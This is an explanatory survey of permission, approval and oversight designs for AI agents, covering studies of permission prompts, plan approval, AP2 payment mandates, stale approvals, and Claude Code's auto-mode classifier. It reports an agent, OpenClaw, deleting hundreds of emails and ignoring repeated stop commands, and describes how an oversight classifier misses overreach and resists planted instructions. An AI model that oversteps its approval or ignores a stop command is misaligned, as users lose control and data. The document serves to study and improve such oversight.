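Li and colleagues tested the system on 984 sequences of tool calls, which a model had generated and the researchers had checked. It let 98.3% of the permitted calls through without asking and caught 99.4% of those that went beyond an approval or broke an absolute rule. The system was weakest at applying absolute rules. Among the sequences that used several services and tested such a rule, it handled every step correctly in only 74%. One difficulty was that some rules needed distinctions the system can't express, such as who counts as an external guest at a meeting.

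The team also replayed 50 real sessions by six developers. Of 1,435 tool calls, 291 went beyond what the user had approved, and Conleash caught 278 of them. Ordinary "always allow" permissions caught none, since they cover every use of a tool. Claude Code's auto mode caught six, but it is designed to detect dangerous actions rather than track the limits of earlier approvals.

These results show that Conleash is good at enforcing its own definition of a limit. The researchers used the same definition to decide which calls counted as violations, so the test can't show whether users would have objected to those calls. An agent that moves from one project folder to another crosses a boundary but may be doing exactly what the user wants. The sessions averaged almost six crossings each, and if most were harmless, Conleash would add to the prompts that people learn to ignore.

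In a study with 16 participants, people chose a lasting permission in 46% of their decisions with Conleash and 13% with ordinary prompts, and 15 of them preferred Conleash. This looks promising because Conleash's lasting permissions are narrower than those in ordinary prompts. But 13 of the 16 had said they normally click "always allow" just to dismiss a prompt, and people with that habit might eventually pick the broadest option every time. The study was too short to show whether they would, and it did not check whether the permissions matched what participants wanted on reflection. Conleash also can't yet limit a permission to a period, such as "allow for today".

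In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of involving the user in permission decisions, using three scenarios and three kinds of simulated user. They found that user input could greatly improve privacy and security, and that help from a model could reduce the effort. No design was best in every situation. One of the six turns a single decision into a broader rule, and Yan notes that a rule that suited the original case sometimes did not fit a later one. Simulated users make such problems easier to find, but they can't show how often real people would confirm an overly broad rule.

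### Predicting what the user would decide

A more ambitious remedy is to predict the user's answers, so that she writes few rules or none. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant and decide which of their data it could share with tools such as a travel service or a bank. For each item, they could choose to share it always, share it this time, refuse this time or never share it.

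The team then built a program that predicts a person's answers by combining two methods. One uses a language model to make predictions from the person's background and earlier decisions, and the other uses the answers of people with similar preferences. Together they predicted 85.1% of the answers correctly. When the program made predictions only if its confidence was very high, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered just 26% of the requests, and the user would have had to answer the rest.

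The 85.1% is only about 16 points higher than a program would have scored by sharing everything, because the test included only the answers "always" and "never", and people chose "always" 69% of the time. With no record of a person's earlier decisions, the team's program scored 66.9%, slightly worse than sharing everything. Decisions on one to four earlier tasks raised its score to 77.7%, so it does learn something useful about individuals. But even with the full history, it would have shared about 15% of the data that participants never wanted to share.

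The test also left out cases in which people wanted the assistant to ask again, so the program's accuracy on them is unknown. When the task needed the data, participants chose "always" about 34% of the time and "never" about 11%, which means they wanted to be asked again in more than half of the cases. These cases resemble the "ask" rules in Yan's experiment, and reliable predictions would be most valuable for them but are probably hardest to make.

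Even a perfect prediction would reproduce the user's mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed certain data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. Their answers were also hypothetical, and people might be more careful with their real bank details. A prediction could match what a user would want on reflection better than a hurried click does, but only if the program learned from decisions the user had thought about.

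Wu and colleagues found that the program worked best where people's preferences were consistent. It correctly predicted every decision about hobbies and fitness goals, but only 59% of those about payment details. Most of its errors on payment details were refusals, and it would have withheld 87.5% of the payment details that participants were always willing to share. If Marta relied on it for her trip, her agent would probably share her travel preferences but withhold her payment details at checkout, leaving it unable to complete the purchase unless she had authorized the payment another way.

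## Approving a plan, a budget or a payment before the agent starts

Marta can also authorize the payment for this trip alone, by approving the agent's plan, setting a budget or signing a mandate for a particular purchase before the agent starts. She knows much more then than when she writes a rule for all payments, because she knows the city, the dates and the purpose of the trip. But she doesn't yet know which flights will still be available when the agent buys one, or what they will cost.

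### What a plan contains

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research agent from Microsoft that starts work only when the user accepts a plan. If the request is unclear, the agent first asks a question about it. It presents the plan as a list of steps in plain language, each with a title, details and the name of the component that will carry it out, such as the web browser. The user can rewrite a step, send a comment, ask for a new plan or accept the current one.

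A user can spot a problem in a plan even when the request was clear. In the team's example, a user asks for a laptop charger and the agent plans to look on Amazon, but the user knows that only the manufacturer's website sells the official one. Marta might similarly see "Book a hotel near the venue" and add that she wants one on a quiet street.

Magentic-UI's plans are in plain language so that people can easily read and edit them, but software can't check exactly whether the agent has kept to a phrase like "near the venue". While the agent works, a model regularly assesses whether the plan still fits. If the hotel is full, the agent can draw up a new plan, which the user must also approve. But if the model counts a hotel across the river as near the venue, the agent will book it without proposing a new plan. Through a separate check, Magentic-UI still asks the user about actions that seem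 irreversible, even when they follow the plan.

In a study of the system, 12 people each tried it for an hour. Seven edited a plan before it ran, usually to add a personal preference, and ten changed something while the agent was working, with mixed success. Three complained that the agent had ignored their changes. Three people, including some of the same ones, found it excessive to have to approve a plan again after requesting a change to it. The study is too small to show how often plans go wrong, but it suggests that people don't think of all their preferences when they first read a plan.

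Checking an agent's work during the task may be worthwhile even after approving a plan, a budget or a payment. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming the agent's work at intermediate points cut completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants strongly preferred it. These results don't show that people made better decisions.

### What a 39% rejection rate can show

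Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for single actions. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people review plans more closely. That may be true, but the two rates would differ even if people reviewed both equally closely.

A rejected plan is often a request for changes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that developers revise plans with their agents and suggest solutions to steer the agents away from known mistakes. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejections it counted were requests for changes. If users eventually approved every plan, after sending some back for revision, a 39% rejection rate would mean 39 revisions for every 61 approved plans, and no user would have stopped the agent from going ahead.

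A plan also combines several decisions, any of which can draw an objection. If a user objects to each action with a probability of 3%, independently of the others, the probability that she objects to something in a plan with *n* actions is

1 − 0.97^*n*

This is 14% for five actions and 39% for sixteen. Most plans probably contain fewer than sixteen real decisions, so this could explain a good part of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it. People may also ask for plans mainly when a task is large or uncertain, and more of those plans would deserve rejection.

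To find out whether people reject the right plans, researchers have to know which plans are faulty.

### Experiments with faulty plans

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised an agent through six simulated tasks, including a credit card payment, a flight booking and a trip to Japan. Three of the agent's plans were good and three had flaws. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both and some neither. The table shows how often the agent completed the task correctly.

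| What participants could do | All six tasks | Currency exchange (flawed plan) | Alarm setting (good plan) | Trip to Japan (good plan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 54% | 0% | 95% | 6% |
| Edit the plan | 47% | 10% | 75% | 3% |
| Correct actions | 53% | 0% | 89% | 23% |
| Both | 56% | 13% | 82% | 22% |

Involving people in planning did not significantly change average accuracy, because it helped with some tasks and hurt others. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, although the agent could perform only one action per step. Splitting the step would have fixed this, but most participants who had the chance failed to do it. On the alarm task, some participants spoiled a plan that would have worked. Editing also lowered the average quality of the other two good plans.

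An agent can still make mistakes when carrying out an approved plan. For the trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could correct individual actions sometimes caught this, while those who had only edited the plan had no chance to.

Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Those who couldn't edit the plans distrusted the flawed ones only about 13% of the time. He and colleagues suggest that plausible, well-organized plans misled them. But the 13% figure overstates their gullibility, because the researchers counted the credit card plan as flawed even though the agent completed that task correctly 78% of the time without help. Trusting that plan was usually reasonable. The currency exchange task is stronger evidence that plans misled people, since about 84% of these participants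 trusted a plan that never worked as written. However, they had to remember a technical rule from the tutorial to spot the flaw.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an old model that made many mistakes current agents would avoid. When plans are better, users have fewer errors to fix but can do just as much damage by editing, although a better agent may also cope with a bad edit. The researchers scored every plan against a set answer, so the experiment mainly tested whether people could find errors. It could not show the benefit of adding a personal preference, which was the usual reason for editing in the Magentic-UI study and may be Marta's main reason for reading a plan.

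Mozannar and colleagues also tested their agent with users simulated by language models. When the simulated user had extra information about the task, the completion rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. This gain can't be credited to planning alone, because the simulated user could help during the task as well as with the plan, and it supplied the final answer itself in 18% of tasks.

Asking the right question might help people notice flaws. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth saw no questions. For Marta's trip, a question about assumptions could reveal that the agent's plan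 assumes she will arrive on the first morning of the conference.

People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often. They did significantly better than the "what if" group but not significantly better than people who saw no questions. However, the team's adjusted analysis ranks the groups for accuracy in the reverse order. It also reverses the comparison between tasks with and without errors, so the team may have coded accuracy backwards. The experiment therefore gives only weak support for adding such questions.

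### How a payment mandate works

Unlike an approved plan, a mandate sets limits that the airline and Marta's card company can check. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, in September 2025 with support from more than 60 firms, including American Express and Mastercard, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Despite this support, shops may not yet accept such mandates, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication, is still working on the standard.

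AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes an authorization as two linked records. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the seller. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and with which card, and goes to the company that supplies the card credentials and, where applicable, the card network. The seller therefore doesn't have to learn how much the user was willing to spend, although the seller's payment processor may.

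Both records carry digital signatures. The signer's software computes a signature from the record and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the record and whether it has changed since. AP2 also uses hashes, which are short codes computed from a document. If the document changes, so does its hash. A hash ties the payment to one basket of goods, so nobody can reuse the authorization for a different one.

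If the buyer is present, the process runs as follows:

1. The agent assembles a basket, and the seller signs a description of it.
2. A trusted screen shows the buyer the exact basket and payment.
3. She confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the screen's software signs both mandates.
4. The seller and the payment companies check the mandates before completing the purchase.

AP2 requires the trusted screen to run on ordinary code, because it treats every AI agent as a potential attacker.

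If the buyer will be absent, she confirms limits on the same kind of screen before any basket exists. The software signs these as "open" mandates, which also contain the agent's public key. The agent later uses the matching private key to sign "closed" mandates for an exact basket, so the companies can tell that the right agent made the purchase. Older descriptions, such as PayPal's, call the mandate a "cart mandate" when the buyer is present and an "intent mandate" when she is absent.

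Card networks can take part in these checks and issue a payment credential that works only for the approved purchase. The Mastercard system in the November 2026 flight demonstration did something similar for a buyer who was present.

### One mandate and three purchases

Suppose Marta wants her agent to buy the flight while she is at work. She puts 300 of her 900 euros towards it and leaves 600 for the hotel. AP2 can limit total spending over repeated payments, but its current rule for listing acceptable items can't be spread over several checkouts. The flight and the hotel therefore get separate mandates. In plain language, the one for the flight might contain:

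| Field | Marta's limit | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | One named airline | Airline and card-credential company |
| Items | One ticket, from a list of six return fares | Airline |
| Amount | At most 300 euros | Card-credential company |
| Card | Her credit card | Card-credential company |
| Link | Hash of the open checkout mandate | Card-credential company |
| Agent's key | The key her agent must sign with | Both |
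| Expiry | Friday at 18:00 | Both |
| Signature | Added after she confirms on the trusted screen | Both |

By Wednesday, her agent is considering three of the six fares:

| Fare | Airline's check | Payment check | Marta's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 euros, leaving at 10:15 | Passes | Passes | Wants it |
| 340 euros, after a price rise | Passes | Fails | Would need to think about it |
| 180 euros, non-refundable, leaving at 6:00 | Passes | Passes | Would regret it |

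The mandate works as intended for the 240-euro and 340-euro fares. If the agent tries to pay 340 euros, the card-credential company refuses to release a credential and returns an error. AP2 lets a company respond to an unresolved limit by asking the buyer to return and approve the exact purchase. If the other flights sold out, Marta could then decide whether to spend another 40 euros on this one.

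The mandate allows the 6 a.m. flight because Marta never turned her dislike of early mornings into a limit. She might not have seen the departure time when she approved the list, since AP2 requires only an identifier and a title for each item. If the titles included the times, she could remove the early flight from the list. Developers could also add a limit on departure times, because AP2 allows new types of constraint, but the airline's software would have to be able to check it.

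More detailed limits can also rule out good options. If Marta approves a list of six fares, the agent can't buy a better one that appears on Wednesday. Without the list, the agent could buy the new fare, but it could also buy anything else the airline sells for up to 300 euros. According to AP2, the limits bound the worst outcome even when the agent chooses badly. Marta can't lose more than 300 euros, though she may still spend 180 on a flight she doesn't like.

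For choices like this, the agent could find suitable options under the mandate and let Marta pick one. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents that operate websites, found that participants disliked an agent choosing among several valid options without consulting them. The agent asked before sensitive actions such as placing an order, but by then it had made the choice they cared about.

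### Proof of authority in a dispute

If Marta later disputes the charge, someone examining the mandates and receipts can check the signatures, recompute the hash of the basket and confirm that the receipts refer to the same mandates. They can then compare the purchase with each limit. AP2 doesn't cover how to resolve the dispute, so the outcome depends on the law and the card company's rules.

Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, argues that European rules on representatives can already settle much of the question of when an AI agent's purchases bind its user. Because the agent isn't a legal person, the answer depends on what authority the user gave it. Purchases within that authority bind the user. Those beyond it generally don't, unless the seller had good reason to believe that the agent was allowed to act (apparent authority). The European Union's updated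 digital identity rules also provide for a digital wallet that can hold proof of an agent's spending limit. Merchants will be able to check that proof as the system comes into use.

On this account, Marta is bound by the 240-euro purchase. If the 340-euro payment went through, the mandate would support her claim that the agent exceeded its authority and would show which company should have stopped it. In a dispute over the 6 a.m. flight, however, the same record helps the airline, because it proves that she authorized any of the six fares, and regretting the purchase later doesn't change that.

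Marta might still argue that she had made a legally relevant mistake or that the screen had misled her. Rida notes that the familiar grounds for challenging consent still apply, and that European law prohibits some manipulative interfaces. But AP2's mandates have no field for how the screen presented the fares, so Marta would need other evidence, such as a screenshot, to show that the screen had hidden the departure times.

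The strength of the proof also depends on whose key signed the open mandates. Under AP2, the user can sign with their own key, or the company that provides the agent can sign with its key after the user confirms. If Marta says she never approved the purchase at all, the company's signature proves only that its software recorded an approval. The airline would then have to rely on the company's account of how it identified her and what she confirmed.

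## Keeping an advance approval up to date

A signed mandate can prove that Marta authorized a hotel room on Monday, but not that she still wants one on Thursday, after the conference has moved online. Standing rules have the same weakness, because software keeps applying them until somebody changes them. An advance approval can stop matching the user's considered wish for several reasons:

| Reason | Example | Who could notice |
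|---|---|---|
| The facts change | The conference moves online | The agent, if it reads the organizers' email |
| The agent gains new abilities | Marta allowed web browsing when the agent could only read pages, and now it can also fill in forms | The company that updates the agent |
| The user's wishes change | Marta told the agent to accept dinners, but now wants her evenings free | Marta |
| The user misjudged the later situation | Marta banned taxis from her desk, and is now standing in the rain at midnight | Marta, once she is there |

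An approval based on a misjudgement never fitted the situation, so it isn't strictly stale. But to an observer it looks the same as a stale approval, and reviewing the decision can correct either kind.

An agent's new abilities are easy to overlook because it may gain them without the user changing anything. The agent may find new tools while running, and *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* points out that no central authority verifies that a tool's name and description cover everything it does. Suppose Marta allows every tool from a travel service that offers only searches. If the service later adds a booking tool, her rule allows that too. Software could detect the new tool by comparing the current list with the one she approved, but it would miss a change in what an existing tool does if its description stayed the same.

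### A lost instruction

An agent can also act against a user's wishes when her instructions are up to date. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent started deleting emails. Simon Willison, a software developer, quoted her account on his blog and described a screenshot of the exchange. Yue wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" within about two minutes, but the agent carried on. According to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), it deleted hundreds of emails, and she had to intervene physically after failing to stop it remotely.

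Yue said the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which software shortens a long conversation to fit the amount of text a model can handle at once, and that her instruction was lost in the process. This explanation may be incomplete. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she says she had previously deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, but was still unsure whether she had missed something.

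Whatever the cause, Yue's wish stayed the same throughout, so this was not a stale approval, and an expiry date would not have helped. Repeating the instruction might have put it back in the model's context, but the model also failed to follow three new messages. Yue lacked an "ask" rule for deletions, enforced outside the model. A command to stop needs the same enforcement, because a user can't reliably withdraw an approval by sending a message that the model may not follow.

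Her reason for trusting the agent had gone out of date, though. The same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox, but that experience was a poor guide to how the agent would handle a much larger one.

### How long treatment preferences last

Most of the evidence on whether people keep to their advance choices comes from medicine, where a directive may have to stand for years. In *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014) reviewed earlier studies and found that preferences mostly remain stable, as van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues (2018) report in *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*. The 2014 review also found that people who had completed a directive were more consistent than others.

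In *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) reviewed 25 later studies with 5,711 patients and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Murali and colleagues argue that earlier reviews relied on studies that asked patients only twice, a short time apart.

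Asking more often reveals more changes, but it can also make fixed preferences seem to change. Suppose every patient has a fixed preference but gives the opposite answer one time in ten, perhaps because of a bad day or a confusing question. If researchers ask twice, 18% of patients will seem to have changed their minds. If they ask seven times, the most in any of these studies, 52% will.

Among the 15 better studies, each extra round of questions was associated with about 7 percentage points more patients changing their preferences, while the length of the study made no detectable difference. If preferences drifted steadily, longer studies should have found more change, so the results fit better with preferences that move back and forth, or with answers that vary at random. Murali and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because it includes only 15 studies. When a study reported several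 figures, they used the highest, which makes preferences look less stable. A few studies counted patients who dropped out as unchanged, which has the opposite effect.

The rate of change also differs greatly between groups. *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer* (2019) followed 104 people who chose between prolonging life and staying comfortable. After one month, 81% gave the same answer. In *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013), 86% of 85 older people in Spain had the same preferences after 18 months.

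Van Wijmen and colleagues found the most stable preferences. They followed more than 5,700 Dutch people with advance directives for up to six years. Every 18 months, they asked those who had been through an event such as an illness or a death in the family whether their preferences had changed. About 97% said their preferences were the same or stronger. But someone who has forgotten an earlier view will report no change. Among members of a right-to-die association who had been through such an event, fewer than 2% said their preferences had changed, yet 6% to 10% had altered a directive or written a new one. Some may only have been clarifying what they already wanted.

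None of these rates applies directly to booking flights. Serious illness changes people's bodies and moods far more than a normal week does, and patients must choose between treatments they may never have had. Marta has flown many times, so her general tastes in travel are probably more stable than a cancer patient's wishes about care. But she may have given far less thought to a rule about dinner invitations than patients give to a directive.

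The causes of change are more likely to apply to approvals for agents. Murali and colleagues found that patients' preferences changed along with their health, emotions and understanding of the prognosis. In one study, patients who began without a clear preference about where to die were the most likely to change. An agent should therefore pay more attention to what has happened since an approval than to how old the approval is, and should trust a firm instruction for longer than a vague one.

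### Choosing for a later state of mind

People may also choose badly in advance because they can't fully imagine how they will feel. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people usually know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. They call this projection bias. If *u*(*c*, *s*) is the value of something *c* to a person in state *s*, then a person now in state *s*′ predicts that value as

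(1 − α)*u*(*c*, *s*) + α*u*(*c*, *s*′)

With α = 0 the prediction is correct, and with α = 1 the person assumes she will feel exactly as she does now.

In an experiment they describe that is close to everyday delegation, office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Some chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were hungry. The snack would arrive at one of those same two times. The table shows how many chose an unhealthy snack.

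| | Will be hungry next week | Will be full next week |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

Loewenstein and colleagues suggest treating the groups whose present and future hunger matched as showing people's real preferences. Those groups differed by 52 percentage points. Workers who were hungry but expected to be full adjusted by 36 points, about 69% of the adjustment they needed. Those who were full but expected to be hungry adjusted by 30 points, or about 58%. This estimate of the bias is rough because it compares different groups, not the same person in two states.

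The bias also affects prices. In another study, people imagined owning a coffee mug and said how much they would sell it for. When they later received the mug, they wanted significantly more for it. Marta might likewise tell her agent to accept 100 euros from an airline for moving to a later flight, then find that 100 euros isn't enough once she has the ticket.

Stronger feelings can cause the same problem. *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap* summarizes a finding that smokers who were not craving a cigarette underestimated how much they would value one when they were. Few tasks people delegate to an agent involve cravings that strong, so the snack experiment is probably a better guide to the size of the error. In that experiment, most people would have made the same choice in either state. The problem matters most for rules that people set when they are comfortable and that still apply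 when they are tired, hungry or late.

Loewenstein and colleagues also show how small errors can accumulate. Someone who can buy a durable item on any day tends to buy it on a day when she values it unusually highly. If returning it is harder than buying it, people buy too much on average, even if they are equally likely to overvalue and undervalue things. Permissions for agents seem open to the same effect. A user in a hurry clicks "always allow", and she gets no prompt to revoke it on a calmer day.

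Making people think about how they will adapt sometimes improves their predictions. In research that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, it brought healthy people's predictions about living with an illness closer to what patients reported. Before accepting Marta's ban on taxis, an agent could similarly ask her to picture arriving at midnight with a suitcase. Renewing the ban at her desk would help less, because she would be in the same state as when she first made it. However, if she made a rule to guard against a later temptation, as with her ban on seat upgrades, feeling that temptation is no reason to drop the rule.

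### Self-binding directives in practice

Some psychiatric patients make a kind of Ulysses contract called a self-binding directive. While they are well, they consent to compulsory treatment during a future crisis and tell doctors to overrule any refusal at that time. Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008, but few people have completed one.

There seem to be no trials of self-binding directives, so the evidence comes from surveys and interviews. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed seven patients who had one, 13 professionals and a policy expert. Most thought the benefits outweighed the risks, though people who had rejected the idea were not in the sample. They said little about whether the earlier self should have authority over the later one. Their worries were mainly practical:

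- Several feared that nobody would update the directives, which would then no longer match what patients wanted.
- One patient's directive allowed for "a bit of excitement", and she found it hard to say where that ended and illness began.
- A hospital treated another patient for a week without knowing that she had asked for immediate medication, because the team with her directive had not passed it on.
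- A crisis could develop faster than the legal procedure for using the directive, which can take over four weeks according to Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*.

Ordinary psychiatric advance directives, which record preferences without binding the patient, have stronger evidence. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized trial of 394 patients in France. Peer workers, who had themselves experienced mental illness, offered one group help with writing a directive. Over the next year, hospitals admitted 27.0% of this group against their will, compared with 39.9% of the control group.

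The documents themselves may not explain the whole effect. Of the 196 patients in the first group, 107 wrote a directive, and only 29 used it in a crisis. The groups also differed less in the share of patients admitted to hospital for any reason, at 35.7% and 39.9%. Some patients may have agreed to admission when they would otherwise have refused, perhaps because of the conversations with their helpers. If so, preparing for the decision mattered at least as much as making it early.

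Research on compulsory treatment in general also gives reason for caution about overriding people. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, a study in ten European countries, interviewed 1,353 patients three months after an involuntary admission. About 37% did not approve of the admission in hindsight. These patients had not necessarily consented in advance, and a third of the participants did not give an interview.

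Self-binding directives apply only when illness has impaired a person's ability to decide, so they can't justify an agent that refuses to let Marta change her mind. They are more useful as a practical model. Dutch law requires a directive to describe when it applies, how long treatment may last and when it must stop, and a standing approval for an agent could include the same details. One Dutch patient added to her directive after each episode because she had learned more about what she wanted. Marta could likewise review her rules after the trip, when she knows how they worked.

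### Expiry, renewal and withdrawal

An expiry date protects users from approvals they have forgotten. It works best when it is tied to the task, so that permission to book the Lisbon trip ends when the trip does. But a date chosen in advance can't account for later changes. Marta's mandate became outdated on Wednesday but didn't expire until Friday. A shorter mandate might have prevented the hotel payment, but only if it happened to expire before the payment was made.

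To catch such changes, the software can record the facts on which an approval depends and ask again when one of them changes. Marta might approve paying for the room on the condition that the conference takes place in Lisbon. Before paying, the agent would check the organizers' latest message, and if the conference was no longer taking place there, it would pause the payment and ask her. The software could also ask again when the agent gets a new tool or a major update, or when the task becomes much larger. Choosing which facts to record is difficult, because Marta would soon stop reading the questions if she got one for every changed departure time.

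Data-protection rules treat consent in a similar way, although they concern the use of personal data rather than agents' actions. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office says that consent is likely to degrade over time and that how long it lasts depends on the context. If an organization's purposes change, the original consent may no longer cover what it does. European data-protection law also requires organizations to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it.

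Few of the designs that Michael and Roesner surveyed come close to that standard. A user who can allow payments with one click should be able to stop them with one click, from the same screen. Notice of the withdrawal also has to reach everyone who could still act on the approval. If Marta cancels a mandate in her agent's app but the card company doesn't learn of it, a purchase could still go through.

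Software can remove unused permissions automatically. Since version 11, released in 2020, Android has reset sensitive permissions, such as access to the camera or location, for apps that the owner hasn't opened for a few months. The owner can exempt an app, and an app that needs a permission again can ask for it. An agent could do the same with a shell command that someone allowed permanently last year and hasn't needed since. A mistake usually means one extra prompt. But an approval that the agent relies on every day would stay in force, even if the user no longer wanted it.

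### How often to renew

For changes that software can't detect, such as a change in the user's taste, the agent has to ask from time to time. A simple model shows how often. Suppose an approval goes stale at a constant rate λ. The user loses *c* per unit of time while it is stale, and *r* each time she renews it. She renews it every *T* units of time, which makes it current again.

If λ*T* is small, the approval goes stale during an interval with a probability of about λ*T*. On average this happens halfway through, so it stays stale for *T*/2. The expected stale time per interval is therefore about λ*T*²/2. Adding the cost of renewal and dividing by *T* gives the average cost per unit of time:

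*r*/*T* + λ*cT*/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −*r*/*T*² + λ*c*/2, equals zero, which gives

*T* ≈ √(2*r*/(λ*c*))

Suppose a renewal takes Marta 2 minutes, her rule has about a 5% chance of going stale each week, and while it is stale she spends 10 minutes a week cleaning up after the agent. With *r* = 2, λ = 0.05 and *c* = 10, *T* is √8, or about 2.8 weeks. Without the approximation, it is about 3.0 weeks. The exact figure matters little, since renewing twice or half as often would increase her total time on renewals and cleanup by only about a quarter.

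Nobody has measured λ for the rules people give their agents, and the medical studies show that it could vary widely. If the cancer patients changed their preferences at a constant rate during the first month, λ was about 0.05 a week, the same as in the example. For the older people in Spain it was about 0.002, which would lengthen the interval to 14 weeks. A company could estimate λ for its own users by showing some of them their old rules and asking whether they would still choose those rules.

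Renewing the approval in response to events would lengthen the interval. If this caught three quarters of the changes, λ for the remaining changes would be a quarter as large and *T* would double to 5.7 weeks.

The model also assumes that Marta reads each renewal request. If she noticed a stale rule only half the time, it would stay in force for an average of 1.5 intervals instead of half an interval, and the best interval would fall to about 1.6 weeks. But asking more often might make her read the requests even less carefully, so a company that followed the formula could make the problem worse. The company would do better to show in each request what the agent recently did under the rule, which would give her something specific to judge.

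Regular renewal makes little sense for approvals that the agent seldom uses. If Marta's agent books one hotel every few months but asks her to renew its permission every three weeks, she will have to answer several questions about bookings that never happen. The agent should instead ask just before it books, when she will also know whether the conference is still in Lisbon.

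## Running without a prompt: automated review, interruption and undo

Asking Marta just before a booking only works if she is there to answer. If she is in a meeting, the agent can wait or carry on without her. If it carries on, a model can review each action in her place, or she can check on the agent from time to time and interrupt it. She can also inspect the results later and reverse what she doesn't like.

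### How auto mode decides

Auto mode, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, doesn't review every action. Claude Code first applies the user's rules, which settle some actions. It then lets the agent read files and edit most files in the working folder, where the user can check the changes later. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a second model called the classifier.

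According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code sends the classifier the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's file of standing instructions. It leaves out the agent's explanations, so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and tool results, which might contain hostile text. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse on a test of overreach. When the classifier received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some actions that users had plainly asked for.

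Leaving out tool results also hides useful facts from the classifier. If the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Marta's dinner invitation could cause a similar problem. She has said she wants nothing posted publicly, and the classifier treats such statements as limits. But it doesn't receive the event page, so it may not know that clicking the reply button publishes her answer.

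The classifier works in two stages. The first gives only a yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same evidence before deciding. In Anthropic's tests, adding the second stage cut the share of ordinary tool calls that were blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of real overreach that was missed from 6.6% to 17%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the classifier treated the request as permission to overwrite the project's history. An earlier approval of a similar action could cause the same error. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every rewording outweighed its benefits.

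### What auto mode refuses and when it asks

The classifier applies its rules in a fixed order, which Anthropic's configuration guide sets out:

1. Hard denials block an action whatever the user says. The built-in one covers sending private data or secrets to outsiders.
2. Soft denials block other risky actions, such as releasing software to customers or overwriting a project's history.
3. Exceptions lift some soft denials, for instance when the agent installs software that the project already lists.
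4. A specific request from the user lifts the soft denials that remain.

A user's request authorizes an action only if it describes the action itself, so "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorize overwriting the repo's history. An approval normally covers only one action. To get past a hard denial, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

A limit that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", stays in force until the user lifts it, unless compaction removes it first. This can happen because the classifier rereads the conversation at each check. Summer Yue thought compaction had removed her instruction to OpenClaw. Compaction doesn't remove a deny rule in the settings.

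The user doesn't have to respond to most blocks, because the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, prompts return until the user approves the prompted action, which switches auto mode back on. If nobody is available to answer, as in an automated overnight run, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with the rest of its work. These thresholds protect against an agent that keeps trying actions the classifier recognizes as dangerous, but not against a harmful action the classifier misses.

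Anthropic also commissioned outside tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built artificial attacks, and the classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterward. Trajectory Labs found that hostile instructions planted in outside content never succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without auto mode, so most of the resistance comes from the agents rather than the reviewer.

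### Cursor's and Codex's reviewers

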